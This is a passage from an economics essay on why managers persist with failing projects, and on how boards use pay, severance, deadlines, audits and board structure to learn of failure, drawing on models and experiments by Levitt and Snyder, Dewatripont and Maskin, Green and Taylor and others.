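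Head offices often give divisions a fixed budget and require new projects to earn more than the firm's cost of capital, even when the firm has plenty of money. Firms reject some good projects under these rules. Shleifer and Vishny suggest the rules are still worthwhile because they slow investment enough for the head office to see how a manager performs before he can commit more money. Generous severance may also help, because it gives a manager less reason to make himself indispensable.

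An entrenched manager doesn't need to hide how the project is going, because the board can know that the original investment was a waste and still be right to keep him. He can be expected to resist anything that would let someone else take over, such as training a deputy, writing down how the plant works or buying standard equipment. A manager who is protecting only his reputation for choosing well has no reason to resist these steps as long as the project continues. Entrenchment is much harder to distinguish from simple enthusiasm than from concern for reputation. Shleifer and Vishny admit that they could hardly disprove the view that a manager who keeps investing in railways simply likes them.

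### Nothing left to lose

Suppose a project has already lost 20 million and stopping now would fix the loss at that figure. If the manager continues, there is a 10% chance that he will recover all of it and a 90% chance that he will lose another 30 million. The average result of continuing is

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −25 million.

The directors dismiss any manager whose project loses more than 15 million. If he stops, he is certain to lose his job. If he continues, he has a 10% chance of keeping it. If the job is worth 1 million to him, continuing is worth 100,000, and he will do so unless he bears at least 0.4% of the firm's losses. The further 30 million doesn't deter him, because the penalty for a larger loss is still dismissal.

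Economists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the idea to leaders at war. Citizens know much less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they have to judge him by its outcome. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because he would lose office if he settled.

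Firms face the same problem. Not firing managers who stop early would end the gamble. In the example, the manager would stop if doing so gave him more than a 10% chance of keeping his job. But expecting lenience would also make him less careful about which projects he starts. And since the directors can't tell a reckless choice from bad luck, firing managers based only on losses will sometimes remove one who decided well.

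In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), a leader may make this gamble even when everyone knows how the war is going. His supporters would be better off if they could credibly promise to keep him after a poor settlement, but he has no reason to believe them because they could remove him once it is signed. He therefore seeks risk when the likely outcome of the war would remove him from office, and avoids it when he is safe.

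Their case is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to let its submarines attack shipping without restriction. By then its leaders doubted that they could win on land. They also feared that a peace without territory or reparations would bring down the monarchy, and they refused to buy support at home with political reform. They approved the attacks knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain's leaders were more confident of winning and were willing to extend the vote, so their positions depended less on the terms of peace. The case shows that the motive was present, but it doesn't show that the motive was decisive, because German officials also believed that time favoured the enemy, and a leader with a secure position might have gambled for that reason alone.

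The phrase was already used for insolvent American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. Suppose a thrift owes depositors 100 million and has assets of 95 million. If it closes, its owners get nothing. A bet with a 10% chance of gaining 40 million and a 90% chance of losing 20 million loses 14 million on average, but it is worth 3.5 million to the owners. They keep the 35 million left after a win and repaying depositors, while the federal deposit insurer covers the extra loss if the bet fails.

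Insolvent thrifts made many such bets in the 1980s. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) blames Congress for letting them stay open. In 1985 the regulator told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14–15 billion. Congress provided $10.8 billion in 1987, but by then the problem was estimated at $50 billion. Congress also relaxed rules and pressed regulators to be patient, often on behalf of thrifts in members' own districts. A history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, cites a later official estimate that the crisis cost $160.1 billion in total.

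Gambling for resurrection produces a pattern of risk-taking that concern for reputation need not produce. The manager who had lost 20 million would turn down a certain recovery of 4 million, because he would still be over the limit, and take the bet that loses 25 million on average. A manager who had lost 14 million would have the opposite bias, and might refuse a good bet because it could push him over the limit. So if managers are trying to avoid dismissal, they should become bolder just past the point at which they expect to lose their jobs, even when everyone can see the results. The two motives can also combine. In *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009), rulers use the outcomes of battles to judge their generals' competence, so the threat of removal itself depends on reputation.

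### Why a funder pays twice

In all these cases, the manager wants to continue at someone else's expense. Sometimes the funder also wants to continue, even though she would not have started the project had she known what she knows now. Past spending may have lowered the remaining cost enough to make finishing worthwhile, so this is not escalation of commitment. It is still a problem, because managers can foresee that she will want to continue.

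*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how this attracts bad projects. Suppose every project needs 10 million to begin. A good project is then finished and pays 16 million. A bad one pays nothing until it gets another 10 million, and then pays 14 million on average, after subtracting the cost of supervising it. The manager knows from the start which kind he has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first 10 million. The manager of a bad project gains 1 million in private benefits if he finishes it, and loses 1 million in wasted effort if the bank stops him.

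| Project | Bank's profit, seen from the start | Bank's further gain after the first 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 − 10 = 6 million | None needed |
| Poor, stopped | −10 million | 0 |
| Poor, refinanced | 14 − 20 = −6 million | 14 − 10 = 4 million |

The bank would like to announce that it never lends twice to the same project, because managers with poor projects would not apply if they believed it. But when an unfinished project comes back, the bank gains 4 million by lending again, and the manager also wants the loan. A written contract doesn't prevent this, because the bank and the manager can agree to cancel it. Managers with poor projects know this, so they apply.

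If 60% of managers have good projects, the bank makes an average of 1.2 million per applicant, compared with 3.6 million if managers believed its threat. If only 40% have good projects, the bank loses money on average, so its best choice is to lend to nobody, which leaves the good projects unfunded too.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai had called this a soft budget constraint. He observed that firms in socialist economies ignored losses because they expected the state to cover them. Maskin (1996) accepts that ideology may have led these states to protect jobs, but looks for an explanation based only on economic differences. In the two-stage model, the budget constraint is soft even when the bank cares only about profit. A state bank that also counted the manager's benefits would refinance even more readily. If finishing were worth only 9.5 million to a private bank, it would refuse to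 lend another 10 million, but the state bank would add the manager's 1 million benefit and agree.

### Dividing the money

Dewatripont and Maskin find that a threat to stop becomes credible if the first lender has no money left and must ask another to pay for the second stage. Their explanation depends on the first lender's supervision of the project. Suppose a poor project pays 56 million if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, and the first lender must spend 56*a*² million on supervision to raise its chance of success to *a*. A lender who would receive the full 56 million chooses *a* = 1/2. She receives 28 million on average and spends 14 million on supervision, which leaves the 14 million in the example.

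The second lender can't see how closely the first has supervised the project. If he expects a 50% chance of success, he will ask for 20 million of the 56 million in return for his 10 million. But the first lender would keep only 36 million after a success, so she would supervise less, and the chance of success would drop to 32%. He would foresee this and ask for 31 million, which would lower the chance to 22%, and so on. No repayment out of the 56 million would cover his risk, so he refuses to lend. Managers with poor projects expect the refusal and do not apply.

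Two lenders can also be firmer than one because a rescue is harder to arrange when more people must agree to it, a point Dewatripont and Maskin take from other work in finance. Either way, the second lender needs to be separate from the first. If the two shared all their information and acted as one, they would refinance just as a single bank does. Splitting the funding also doesn't prevent refinancing if the second stage is so valuable that even a poorly informed lender would fund it.

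A lender's concern for its reputation could produce the same pattern of repeated loans. Rajan's bank managers try to hide a bad loan by lending more to the borrower who can't repay it. To distinguish the two explanations, one can compare the second loan's cost with its return, leaving out the first loan. In the two-stage model, the second loan makes money, both sides know the project is poor, and a new loan officer who didn't make the first loan would make the same decision. If second loans lose money on average and stop when the loan officer changes, reputation is the more likely explanation.

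Firm limits also end some projects that deserve more time. Suppose able managers can choose between the quick project that earns 6 million and a slow one that costs 20 million over two stages and pays 40 million. Halfway through, a lender can't tell a slow excellent project from a poor one. If small lenders assume that every unfinished project is poor, they will refuse to refinance any of them, so able managers will choose quick projects. Only poor projects will then be unfinished, which makes the lenders' assumption correct, and nobody will learn what the slow projects would have earned.

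When 60% of managers are able, small lenders and quick projects produce 3.6 million per applicant. A large lender who backed every project to the end would produce about 6.2 million, even after paying for the poor projects and supervising every project less closely. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on large banks, seemed to plan further ahead than British and American ones. They present the model as consistent with that difference but don't test it. Whether a funder should commit in advance to refusing further money depends on how many slow projects are worth finishing, and a funder who has always stopped at the first stage has no record that would show this.

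## How a board can learn that a project is failing

A board can stop a failing project by refusing it further money, but only if it knows that the project is failing. It usually has to learn this from the manager, who sees the test results and the schedule first. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, for example, it said that he had not been consistently candid with it.

Asking the manager isn't enough if bad news costs him money. In the earlier example, the project costs 10 million to finish and pays 30 million if it succeeds. Suppose the manager gets 2 million for success and nothing otherwise. If he learns that the chance of success is only 10%, finishing will lose the firm 7 million on average. Staying silent earns him 200,000 on average, while telling the board ends the project and his chance of a bonus. He will therefore stay silent even if he has no reputation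 to protect and gets no private benefits from the project.

### Paying for an early warning

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, work out what a board should pay a project's manager. In their model, the manager first decides how hard to work, which the board can't see. He then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and reports to the board, which decides whether to cancel it. The board can reward but not fine him.

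Suppose that working hard costs the manager the equivalent of 360,000 and improves the odds as follows.

| Chance of success | Continuation value, before his pay | How often this happens if he works hard | How often if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7 million | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | −1 million | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 11 million | 50% | 20% |

If the board never cancels, a 2 million bonus for success is just enough to make the manager work hard, because hard work raises his overall chance of success from 28% to 46%. Suppose the board also offers him 200,000 for reporting that the chance is only 10%. He would expect the same amount from staying silent (10% of 2 million), so he loses nothing by reporting it. A manager with a 30% chance expects 600,000 from continuing, so he won't falsely report a 10% chance. The warning saves the firm 7 million in one case out of five without raising the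 manager's average pay, so the board's expected profit after paying him rises from 2.88 million to 4.28 million.

The manager earns most if the project succeeds, less if he gives a warning, and nothing if the project fails without one. Levitt and Snyder show that no other order of pay is better for the board.

In the first best, the board would also cancel projects with a 30% chance of success, since they lose 1 million on average. But managers of these projects will admit the odds only if they are paid at least 30% of the success bonus. The board must then pay the same to managers with a 10% chance, who could claim to have 30%. Since managers now receive more when a project is failing, the board must also raise the success bonus to keep them working. It ends up paying 3 million for success and 900,000 for a warning. Average pay rises by 580,000, while the extra cancellations save only 300,000.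 The board does better to let these projects continue, even though it expects to lose money on them.

Levitt and Snyder give a general formula. Let *k* be the cost of hard work, and suppose the board cancels every project whose chance of success, *x*, is no higher than *z*. The cheapest contract pays the manager

*k*/*D* for success and *zk*/*D* for a warning,

where *D* is the amount by which hard work raises the average of *x* or *z*, whichever is larger. In the example, *D* is 0.18 when *z* is 10% and 0.12 when *z* is 30%. Cancelling more projects makes *D* smaller and both payments larger. When the odds can take any value, a board that wants hard work should always let some projects with a negative expected value continue.

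Cancelling a project is expensive because it destroys the evidence of how hard the manager worked, since nobody will find out whether the project would have succeeded. If the board responds to a warning in a way that preserves this evidence, it doesn't have to pay the manager extra to be candid. Suppose it licenses a rival technology as insurance while the project continues. The manager still gets 2 million if the project succeeds, whatever he reported, so he has no reason to lie.

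The cheaper contract works only if the board lets projects with a 30% chance of success continue. But once a manager has reported those odds, continuing will cost the board 1.6 million on average, including his pay, while cancelling will cost 200,000. If he expects the board to cancel, he will claim a 70% chance instead.

Levitt and Snyder note that the board can avoid this by letting the manager decide. If he gets 2 million for success and 200,000 for stopping, he has no reason to stop unless the chance of success is 10% or lower. In this example, the board could also ask only whether the project is hopeless. Managers who answer no have a 55% chance of success on average, so the board will let them all continue. This works only if the board doesn't also ask how likely success is.

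If the board can do neither, it has to use the more expensive contract, which leaves it with 4 million. Levitt and Snyder find that such a board may even prefer not to seek warnings, particularly when hard work makes a big difference. They suggest it helps if the people in charge are too busy to interfere, or if they move a team off site and give it its own budget.

The manager in Levitt and Snyder's model cares only about money and effort. If ending a project also lowers his future pay by 50,000, as in the earlier reputation example, the payment for a warning has to rise by the same amount.

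The model also takes the project as given, but rewarding managers for admitting failure can attract poor projects. In the soft budget constraint example, suppose a lender stopped every poor project but paid managers more than 1 million for admitting failure early. The lender would attract managers with poor projects, because the payment would more than compensate them for their wasted effort.

### Severance for a chief executive

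Sometimes the board needs to learn that the chief executive is the problem. Inderst and Mueller (2010), in *CEO Replacement Under Private Information*, study a chief executive who privately learns how much the firm is worth under his leadership. The board has to pay him well for staying, or he won't work hard, so he wants to stay even when a successor would do better. Severance pay makes leaving more attractive, but it also rewards a chief executive who has done nothing. They conclude that the best solution may be pay that rises steeply with performance, which makes staying unattractive to bad chief executives.

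Suppose a chief executive who works hard has a 75% chance of turning out to suit the firm. One who coasts has no chance of doing so, but gets private benefits worth 1.5 million. A suitable chief executive has a 60% chance of meeting a profit target, and an unsuitable one has a 10% chance. The board pays no salary, only a bonus of 4 million for meeting the target or severance of 400,000 for leaving.

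An unsuitable chief executive expects 400,000 from staying, the same as his severance, so he is willing to leave, while a suitable one expects 2.4 million and stays. A chief executive who works hard earns 1.9 million on average. Coasting and then collecting the severance has the same total value, so the contract is just enough to make him work. If the board added a guaranteed salary of 1 million for staying, it would have to raise the severance by the same amount, or unsuitable chief executives would stay for the salary. Its average payment would then rise from 1.9 million to 2.9 million.

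In the working paper of the same title, Inderst and Müller (2009) show that a board that wants more bad chief executives to leave has to raise both severance and the pay for staying. The higher pay partly offsets the incentive to leave, so the board lets some chief executives stay even though the firm would be worth more without them. A binding cap on severance would keep even more of them in office. In this model, no chief executive would leave without severance, though critics who call it a reward for failure are right that one who coasts can collect it.

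The board will also be tempted to raise the severance offer later. Once a chief executive has done his work and learned whether he suits the firm, more severance can no longer discourage effort, and it would persuade more unsuitable executives to leave. But if he expects the increase from the start, he will prefer to coast. In the example, he is certain to collect any extra severance if he coasts and has only a 25% chance of collecting it if he works. Inderst and Müller find that the firm is better off if the board can commit not to renegotiate.

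Severance can also discourage other kinds of concealment. Vladimirov argues in *Contract Length and Severance Pay* that longer contracts, by extending a manager's severance protection, can stop him from making results look better than they are or hiding information to keep his job. Longer contracts also make him more expensive to replace.

Some of these models predict that boards dismiss too many chief executives, not too few. Inderst and Müller find that this happens when the board has the private information, because keeping good chief executives means paying them well. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a model in which the chief executive's private information can also lead to too many dismissals, because the board would have to pay her too much to reveal that a project will succeed easily. The post cites an estimate that boards of large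 firms fire more chief executives than is best for shareholders, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

### When a stricter board hears less

Apart from pay, a chief executive may also want to inform the board because it gives better advice when it knows more. But a board that knows more can also overrule him more easily. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) shows that he may therefore tell an independent board less than a friendly one.

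Suppose that running the firm his own way is worth 10 million to the chief executive, or 11 million with well-informed advice, and that he gets nothing if the board overrules him. A friendly board will overrule him 5% of the time if he withholds information and 12% if he shares it. He shares it, because an 88% chance of 11 million is worth 9.68 million on average, and a 95% chance of 10 million is worth 9.5 million. For a strict board, the figures are 10% and 40%. Informing it would cut his expected benefit from 9 million to 6.6 million, so he says nothing. The strict board therefore overrules him less often than the friendly one (10% against 12%), and it gives worse advice because it knows less.

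Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a less independent board. A company can also have one board supervise the chief executive and another advise him, as in several European countries. He can then ask for advice without helping his supervisors. This suggests that rules requiring more independent directors can harm shareholders of companies with a single board, but not shareholders of companies with two.

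The argument applies better to choosing a strategy than to ending a failing project. A chief executive who wants to hide a failure may have little use for advice, so a friendly board may learn no more than a strict one. A friendly board may also learn that a project is failing and let it continue, as SCANA's directors did for a year at V.C. Summer.

### Advice from a manager who prefers delay

Payments and friendly boards are meant to get the manager to share what he knows. A board may also learn a good deal by waiting for him to recommend closure, if he would eventually want to close the project but later than the board would. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a board that keeps the right to decide and can neither pay the manager for his advice nor commit to following it. The paper's main model is about when to invest, but it shows that the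 main results also hold for closing a plant.

In a simple example of theirs, applied to a plant, the right date to close is between 12 and 24 months from now, with every date equally likely. Only the manager knows the date, and he wants to close the plant a month and a half later. The cost of closing at the wrong time rises with the square of the error.

The manager waits until a month and a half after the right date, then recommends closure. The board can now work out that it should have closed the plant earlier, but its best remaining option is to close at once. The manager knows it will do so, so he has no reason to mislead it about the date he prefers.

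If the board has heard nothing after 22.5 months, it closes the plant without a recommendation. By then it knows that the right date is between 21 and 24 months, and 22.5 months is the middle of that range.

The board's typical error (root mean square) in choosing the date is about 1.4 months. If the manager decided, the date would always be 1.5 months too late. If he could report only once, at the start, he could credibly tell the board only whether the right date was before or after 15 months, and the typical error would be 2.3 months. With no report, it would be 3.5 months.

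Grenadier and colleagues show that when the manager prefers moderate delay, a board that keeps authority and listens to him does as well as it could under any rule of this kind without payments, even if it could commit itself to one. Handing him the decision would not improve the result. When he wants to act too early, as a manager who wants to launch a product might, the board can respond to his recommendation by waiting, so he no longer reveals what he knows. Delegating the decision can then be better, provided that his bias is small.

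The size of the bias also matters when the manager prefers delay. If he wanted to keep the plant open six months too long, he would recommend closing it after 18 months at the earliest. The board would have closed it by then without his advice, so it would learn nothing useful from him. The bankers in Halac and Kremer's model, who would rather hide a bad loan for ever than admit to it, are an extreme case. The result therefore helps with a plant manager who doesn't want to move house, but not with someone whose career would end with the project.

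In Grenadier and colleagues' model, a manager speaks sooner if the board may learn the truth from another source at any moment. He gains less from holding back his recommendation because the board may act before he makes it. This is compatible with Adams and Ferreira's result that close monitoring discourages candour. In their model, the board relies on what the chief executive tells it, so he can weaken its monitoring by staying silent. He can't do that if the board gets its information elsewhere.

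### Deadlines and reports of progress

The manager who wants to keep his plant open knows from the start when it should close. But a manager in research and development may know only whether he has made progress, and he may spend the firm's money on something else while claiming to work on the project. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports.

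Their simplest case resembles the search for a compound worth 50 million. The search costs 10 million a year and succeeds after two years on average, but now everyone knows that the approach is sound. The first best is to continue until it succeeds, which is worth 30 million on average, not counting discounting. The manager, however, can secretly use the budget for his own purposes. Doing so is worth φ a year to him, and the search makes no progress in the meantime. If success comes at a rate λ, is worth Π and costs *c* a year to pursue, the board should set a deadline of

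*T* = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − *c*)/φ].

If φ is 5 million, the deadline is about 2.2 years. The manager's reward for success falls from 21 million at the start to 10 million at the deadline. One in three projects reaches the deadline without success, and the board ends it, although finishing it would still be worth 30 million on average. A longer deadline would save some of these projects, but the board would have to pay the manager more because he would have more time to misuse the budget. If φ were only 1 million, the deadline would be 5.4 years and only one project in 15 would reach it.

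Every project in the model is good, so these deadlines end only good projects. When the firm is unsure that its approach is sound, time without a success is also evidence against the project, so a deadline ends some projects that should end.

In Green and Taylor's main model, the manager needs one breakthrough that only he can see and then another that everyone can see. A single deadline works badly because a manager who is still waiting for the first breakthrough shortly before the deadline has almost no chance of making both, so he gives up and misuses the remaining money. The board cannot fix this by ending every project that has made no progress by an earlier date, because a manager without progress would claim to have made some.

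The best contract sets a "soft deadline", before which the manager doesn't need to report anything. At the soft deadline, the board asks whether he has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, he gets a fixed period to finish. If he says no, he goes on probation, during which the board may cancel the project at a random moment. If he reports the breakthrough while on probation, he leaves probation and gets the same fixed period to finish.

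Suppose that period is a year. The board then sets the risk of cancellation so that probation would last a year on average if the manager made no progress. A manager without a breakthrough gains nothing by lying, because a guaranteed year of misusing the budget is worth as much to him as a period of uncertain length that averages a year. He may as well tell the truth and keep working. A manager who has made the breakthrough needs only one more, so he prefers a guaranteed year to the risk of sudden cancellation.

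Green and Taylor also find that it helps the board if reporting progress takes the manager a little time and effort. This makes lying at the soft deadline less attractive, and an honest manager who finishes before then never has to make that effort. Preventing the manager from seeing his own progress doesn't help. The board saves some of what it would pay for honest reports, but loses more because it no longer knows which projects to end.

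A manager can also blame delays on bad luck. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) models a contractor who can invent setbacks, or delay reporting real ones, to hide that he hasn't been working. The best contract again has a soft deadline, with a bonus for finishing early. After a late setback, the sponsor randomly either cancels the project or extends it just long enough to be feasible. A project can therefore run far over schedule for good reasons and still be cancelled.

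Green and Taylor assume that the board can commit to all of this. At the 2.2-year deadline, however, the board could give the manager the same contract again and expect to make another 9 million, and he would like that too. But if he expects an extension, the deadline no longer discourages him from misusing the budget. Random cancellation is at least as hard to carry out, since the lottery can require the board to end a project it would rather continue. In the working paper, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor who can't commit to a lottery gives the contractor more time.

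### Which promises a board can keep

A board could avoid paying for warnings by giving the manager a fixed salary that doesn't depend on the project. He would then lose nothing by reporting bad news, but he would have no financial reason to work hard. In the example with three possible chances of success, the board would always learn the odds but would expect to make only 2.2 million, about half of what it could make with the early-warning contract. A fixed salary might still be a good choice where the board can see how hard people work, or where missing a warning would do far more harm than a few lazy managers.

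The board can do better with outside monitoring. Suppose an auditor has an even chance of discovering that a manager is hiding bad odds, and a manager who is caught gets nothing. Staying silent is then worth half as much to the manager, so the payment for a warning need only be half as large a share of the success bonus. The board can now afford to cancel projects with a 30% chance of success as well, by paying about 330,000 for a warning and 2.2 million for success. This leaves it with 4.57 million before the auditor's fee, compared with 4.28 million without an auditor. It also no longer has to promise to continue projects that lose money.

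Levitt and Snyder expect boards to rely on monitoring where it is easy, as with a bank teller, and on rewards for early warning where it is hard, as in research. They also note that auditors are useful because they have no reason to hide bad news, but that an auditor who realises he has missed something then has a reason to hide it. Consultants also have a reason to hide bad news once they help to run what they are supposed to judge.

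Auditing has its own commitment problem. If auditing works, every manager reports honestly and the auditor never catches anyone, so the board will be tempted to stop paying for audits. The table shows what each arrangement requires of the board.

| Arrangement | What the board must do | When it will prefer not to |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning contract | Let some losing projects continue | When the manager reports poor odds |
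| Severance | Refuse to improve the offer | When the chief executive has done his work |
| Deadline | End a project that is still worth funding | When the deadline passes |
| Probation | Let chance decide | When a promising project loses the lottery |
| Outside audit | Keep paying for checks | When the checks find nothing |
| Advice from a manager who prefers moderate delay | Act on his recommendation | Never, because it is already late |

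Friendly boards don't appear in the table because shareholders make that commitment when they choose the directors. Adams and Ferreira argue that the commitment is credible because board membership changes slowly.

Writing these promises into a contract may not be enough, because the manager wants a later deadline and more severance, and will often be happy to release the board from them. The two could even agree to drop the promise to continue projects with a 30% chance of success. The manager expects 600,000 from continuing, and continuing costs the board 1.6 million, so both would gain if the board paid him 700,000 to stop. But managers whose projects have a 10% chance would then claim 30% to get the same offer, and the cheap early-warning contract would no longer work.

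Such promises are easier to keep if any change needs the approval of someone who gains nothing from breaking them. Inderst and Müller suggest that a compensation committee with independent members could fill this role for severance promises, and that fear of bad publicity may also help. Changes to a project's deadline should likewise need approval from someone who neither runs the project nor stands to profit if it continues.

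## Whether managers behave as the models predict

Paying managers for early warnings makes sense if they hide bad news because reporting it would harm them. If they continue a project because they can't admit to themselves that they chose badly, the payment may achieve little, since they don't believe they have bad news to report. Both kinds of manager keep the project alive and can give reasons for hope, so we can't tell from a list of failed projects which kind is more common.

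### Predictions that differ

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by testing whether persistence changes when outsiders learn more, when someone else makes the decision, or when nobody is watching. They can also test whether people persist more after chance alone has made them pay more. The table shows how each change should affect persistence if only one motive is at work and all else is equal.

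| Reason for persisting | Bad news becomes public | A new manager takes over | Nobody judges the manager | Luck raises the past cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Reputation | Less | Less | No longer than owners would | No change |
| Private benefits of the post | Less, if owners can overrule him | No change | No change | No change |
| Self-justification or sunk cost effect | Little change | Less | Still persists | More |

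Replacing the manager is a convenient test because firms do it often and announce it. It helps distinguish reputation from private benefits as a motive for persisting, since a successor inherits only the private benefits. It can't separate reputation from self-justification, because the successor didn't make the original choice and so has no need to defend it, either to others or to himself.

### Hidden information in the laboratory

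Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions*, studied decisions about failing projects in a laboratory, where experimenters control what each person knows. They looked at what they call adverse selection, in which the manager knows something the firm doesn't and has an incentive to shirk, meaning to put his own interests before the firm's. Their results supported the view that continuing a project under these conditions can be rational for the manager, even though it looks irrational to the owner. *The Impact of Adverse Selection and Risk Propensity on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions* (2012) repeated part of this work with 146 people and got consistent results.

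The economic models predict, more specifically, that private information and private gain do harm only in combination. If experimenters vary both, only one of the four groups, the one with both private information and private gain, should continue a failing project.

*Managers' Adverse Selection in Resource Allocation* (2003) reports that private information and an incentive to shirk both made people more inclined to continue losing projects or choose less profitable ones. If the incentive had this effect without private information, that would not contradict the models as long as the participants had the final say, since no board could then overrule them. It would be harder to explain why private information had this effect without the incentive, because a manager with nothing to gain has no reason to misuse what he knows. In the same experiment, variable pay weakened the tendency to persist.

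Experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia also point to differences in information as a reason managers persist. The researchers see a practical advantage in this explanation, because a firm can change what its owners know and what it pays for, but may not be able to change how its managers think. Dickhaut and Kanodia had helped devise the 1989 theory that the results support.

*The influence of self-interest and ethical considerations on managers' evaluation judgments* (1999) found that participants' level of moral reasoning, as well as their self-interest, affected whether they continued a project. The models leave out moral reasoning, so they may overstate how many managers would hide a failure for a given reward.

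The experiments show that a reason to hide bad news is enough to make some people persist with a failing project. They can't show how often real managers have such a reason, because the experimenters supplied it. If people continue a bad project because they earn more by doing so, the result shows that they understood the incentives, but it is much weaker evidence about why a typical firm's projects run late.

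### Persistence with nobody to impress

Studying people who invest for themselves, with no owner to mislead, better isolates the effect of psychology. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, had participants invest in a project and then decide whether to put in more. The larger the first investment, the less likely participants were to continue, the reverse of what the researchers found with hypothetical stories.

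Negrini and colleagues think caution could explain the reversal, if people consider the project separately from the rest of their money. Suppose someone starts with 20, makes a first investment, and can then pay 6 for an even chance of receiving 18. If the first investment cost 5, he has 15 left and may well accept. If it cost 12, he has only 8 left, and losing 6 more would take most of it. A person who cares about percentage changes in what he has left would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

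The experiment in *Mnemonomics* suggests that memory also affects whether people persist with a project. In its basic version, participants were less eager to complete projects on which they had spent a lot. When the experimenters made it harder to remember why a project had looked attractive, participants became more eager to complete expensive ones. Nobody was judging them in either version. If a firm keeps poor records of its original forecasts, its managers might therefore treat past spending as a reason to continue, even if they are neither vain nor dishonest.

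Other experiments with real money do find escalation. Martens and Orzen, for example, found it and attribute it to a combination of prospect theory and self-justification. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, still call the effect elusive. On this evidence, people who risk their own money can ignore past costs or even overcorrect for them, so a general tendency to be swayed by sunk costs is a poor default explanation for a manager's delay.

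Private investors, who usually answer to nobody for their own savings, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. They tend to sell stocks that have risen and keep stocks that have fallen, which researchers call the disposition effect. With mutual funds they do the reverse, taking their money out after poor returns. *Looking for Someone to Blame* suggests that the difference arises because investors can blame a fund's loss on its manager, whereas a loss on a stock they picked reflects on them.

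That is persistence without an audience, as self-justification predicts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a fund's poor results may be evidence that its manager lacks skill, which is a good reason to leave, whereas a stock that has fallen may be cheap.

### What new managers sell

Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that when a firm's management changed, the firm became more likely to sell a recent acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. Dissatisfied boards are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A board that forces out its chief executive probably wants a new strategy, and would want the business sold whoever took over. But the increase was about the same after apparent retirements at 65 as after resignations, and the timing of a retirement at 65 depends on age rather than on how an acquisition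 performed.

Weisbach concluded only that the results fit several theories in which managers' interests differ from owners'. These include concern for reputation and entrenchment, as Shleifer and Vishny describe it. Entrenchment can produce the same pattern even when the sale comes no later than it should. Suppose an acquired business earns 12 million a year under the old chief executive but would earn only 9 million under his successor, and a buyer would pay the equivalent of 10 million a year for it. The firm should then keep the business until he retires and sell it when he does, even if buying it was a mistake.

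Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, found that the longer a chief executive had been in office, the more the firm invested and the fewer operations it sold off and closed. These swings in investment were of the same order of magnitude as those caused by business cycles or financial constraints. Pan and colleagues' tests generally support an explanation based on conflicts of interest, in which chief executives invest more, and less well, as they become more powerful.

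A new chief executive who sold off his predecessor's bad investments would also sell less in later years, because fewer would be left. This could explain part of the cycle, but not the decline in the quality of what the firm buys.

*Economic studies in project escalation and project selection*, a dissertation that tests a reputation model, found that firms were significantly more likely to discontinue operations after top executives left. It also found less escalation where executives had been with the firm longer. This can be reconciled with the investment cycle, in which long-serving chief executives sell less, because years at a firm include the years before promotion. An executive whose colleagues have known him for decades has less to prove, but long service as chief executive also brings power over the board, which makes escalation more likely.

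The clearest comparison between old and new decision-makers comes from mutual funds, where many managers hold the same kinds of asset. *Inheriting Losers* (Jin and Scherbina, 2011) examined what new managers did with "momentum losers", the stocks with the worst recent returns. New managers sold inherited losers at higher rates than any other group of stocks, even after the study adjusted for what continuing managers were selling at the same time. This held for every kind of fund in the study.

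A blogger's summary of *Change is Good or the Disposition Effect Among Mutual Fund Managers* (2005), an early draft, gives raw figures for funds that replaced their whole team. In the first quarter after the change, the median new manager sold all of an inherited stock from the worst-performing tenth, while continuing managers typically sold about 17%. New managers may sell most of what they inherit, regardless of performance, so the later comparison with other stocks in the same portfolio is better evidence.

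Guenzel (2025) points out in *In Too Deep* that differences in belief are hard to rule out here. The old manager may have kept a stock because he expected it to recover, while the new manager had no such expectation. Jin and Scherbina present evidence that selling the losers improved the funds' performance, so any optimism the old managers had was on average misplaced. Jin and Scherbina accept that the old managers' behaviour could reflect either an inability to ignore sunk costs or a deliberate attempt to protect their careers.

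They also found that new managers from outside the firm sold losing stocks more readily than those promoted from within. An insider may have helped choose the stocks, or may still work with the people who did. But firms may hire outsiders because they want big changes, which would produce the same difference.

Successors have their own incentives to end projects. *How Do CEOs Make Investment Decisions in Their Early Years of Tenure?* notes that colleagues, directors and investors are all unsure of a new chief executive's ability, so he needs to establish a reputation. In Li's argument, this could lead him to end a sound project to look perceptive. He can also blame early losses on his predecessor, and a poor first year makes later years look better. A gap between what old and new managers sell may therefore mean that the old ones sold too little, that the new ones sell too much, or both.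 For stocks, the improvement in fund performance suggests that the old managers were more at fault. Weisbach's results don't settle the question for whole businesses.

### One drug, many rounds and weak banks

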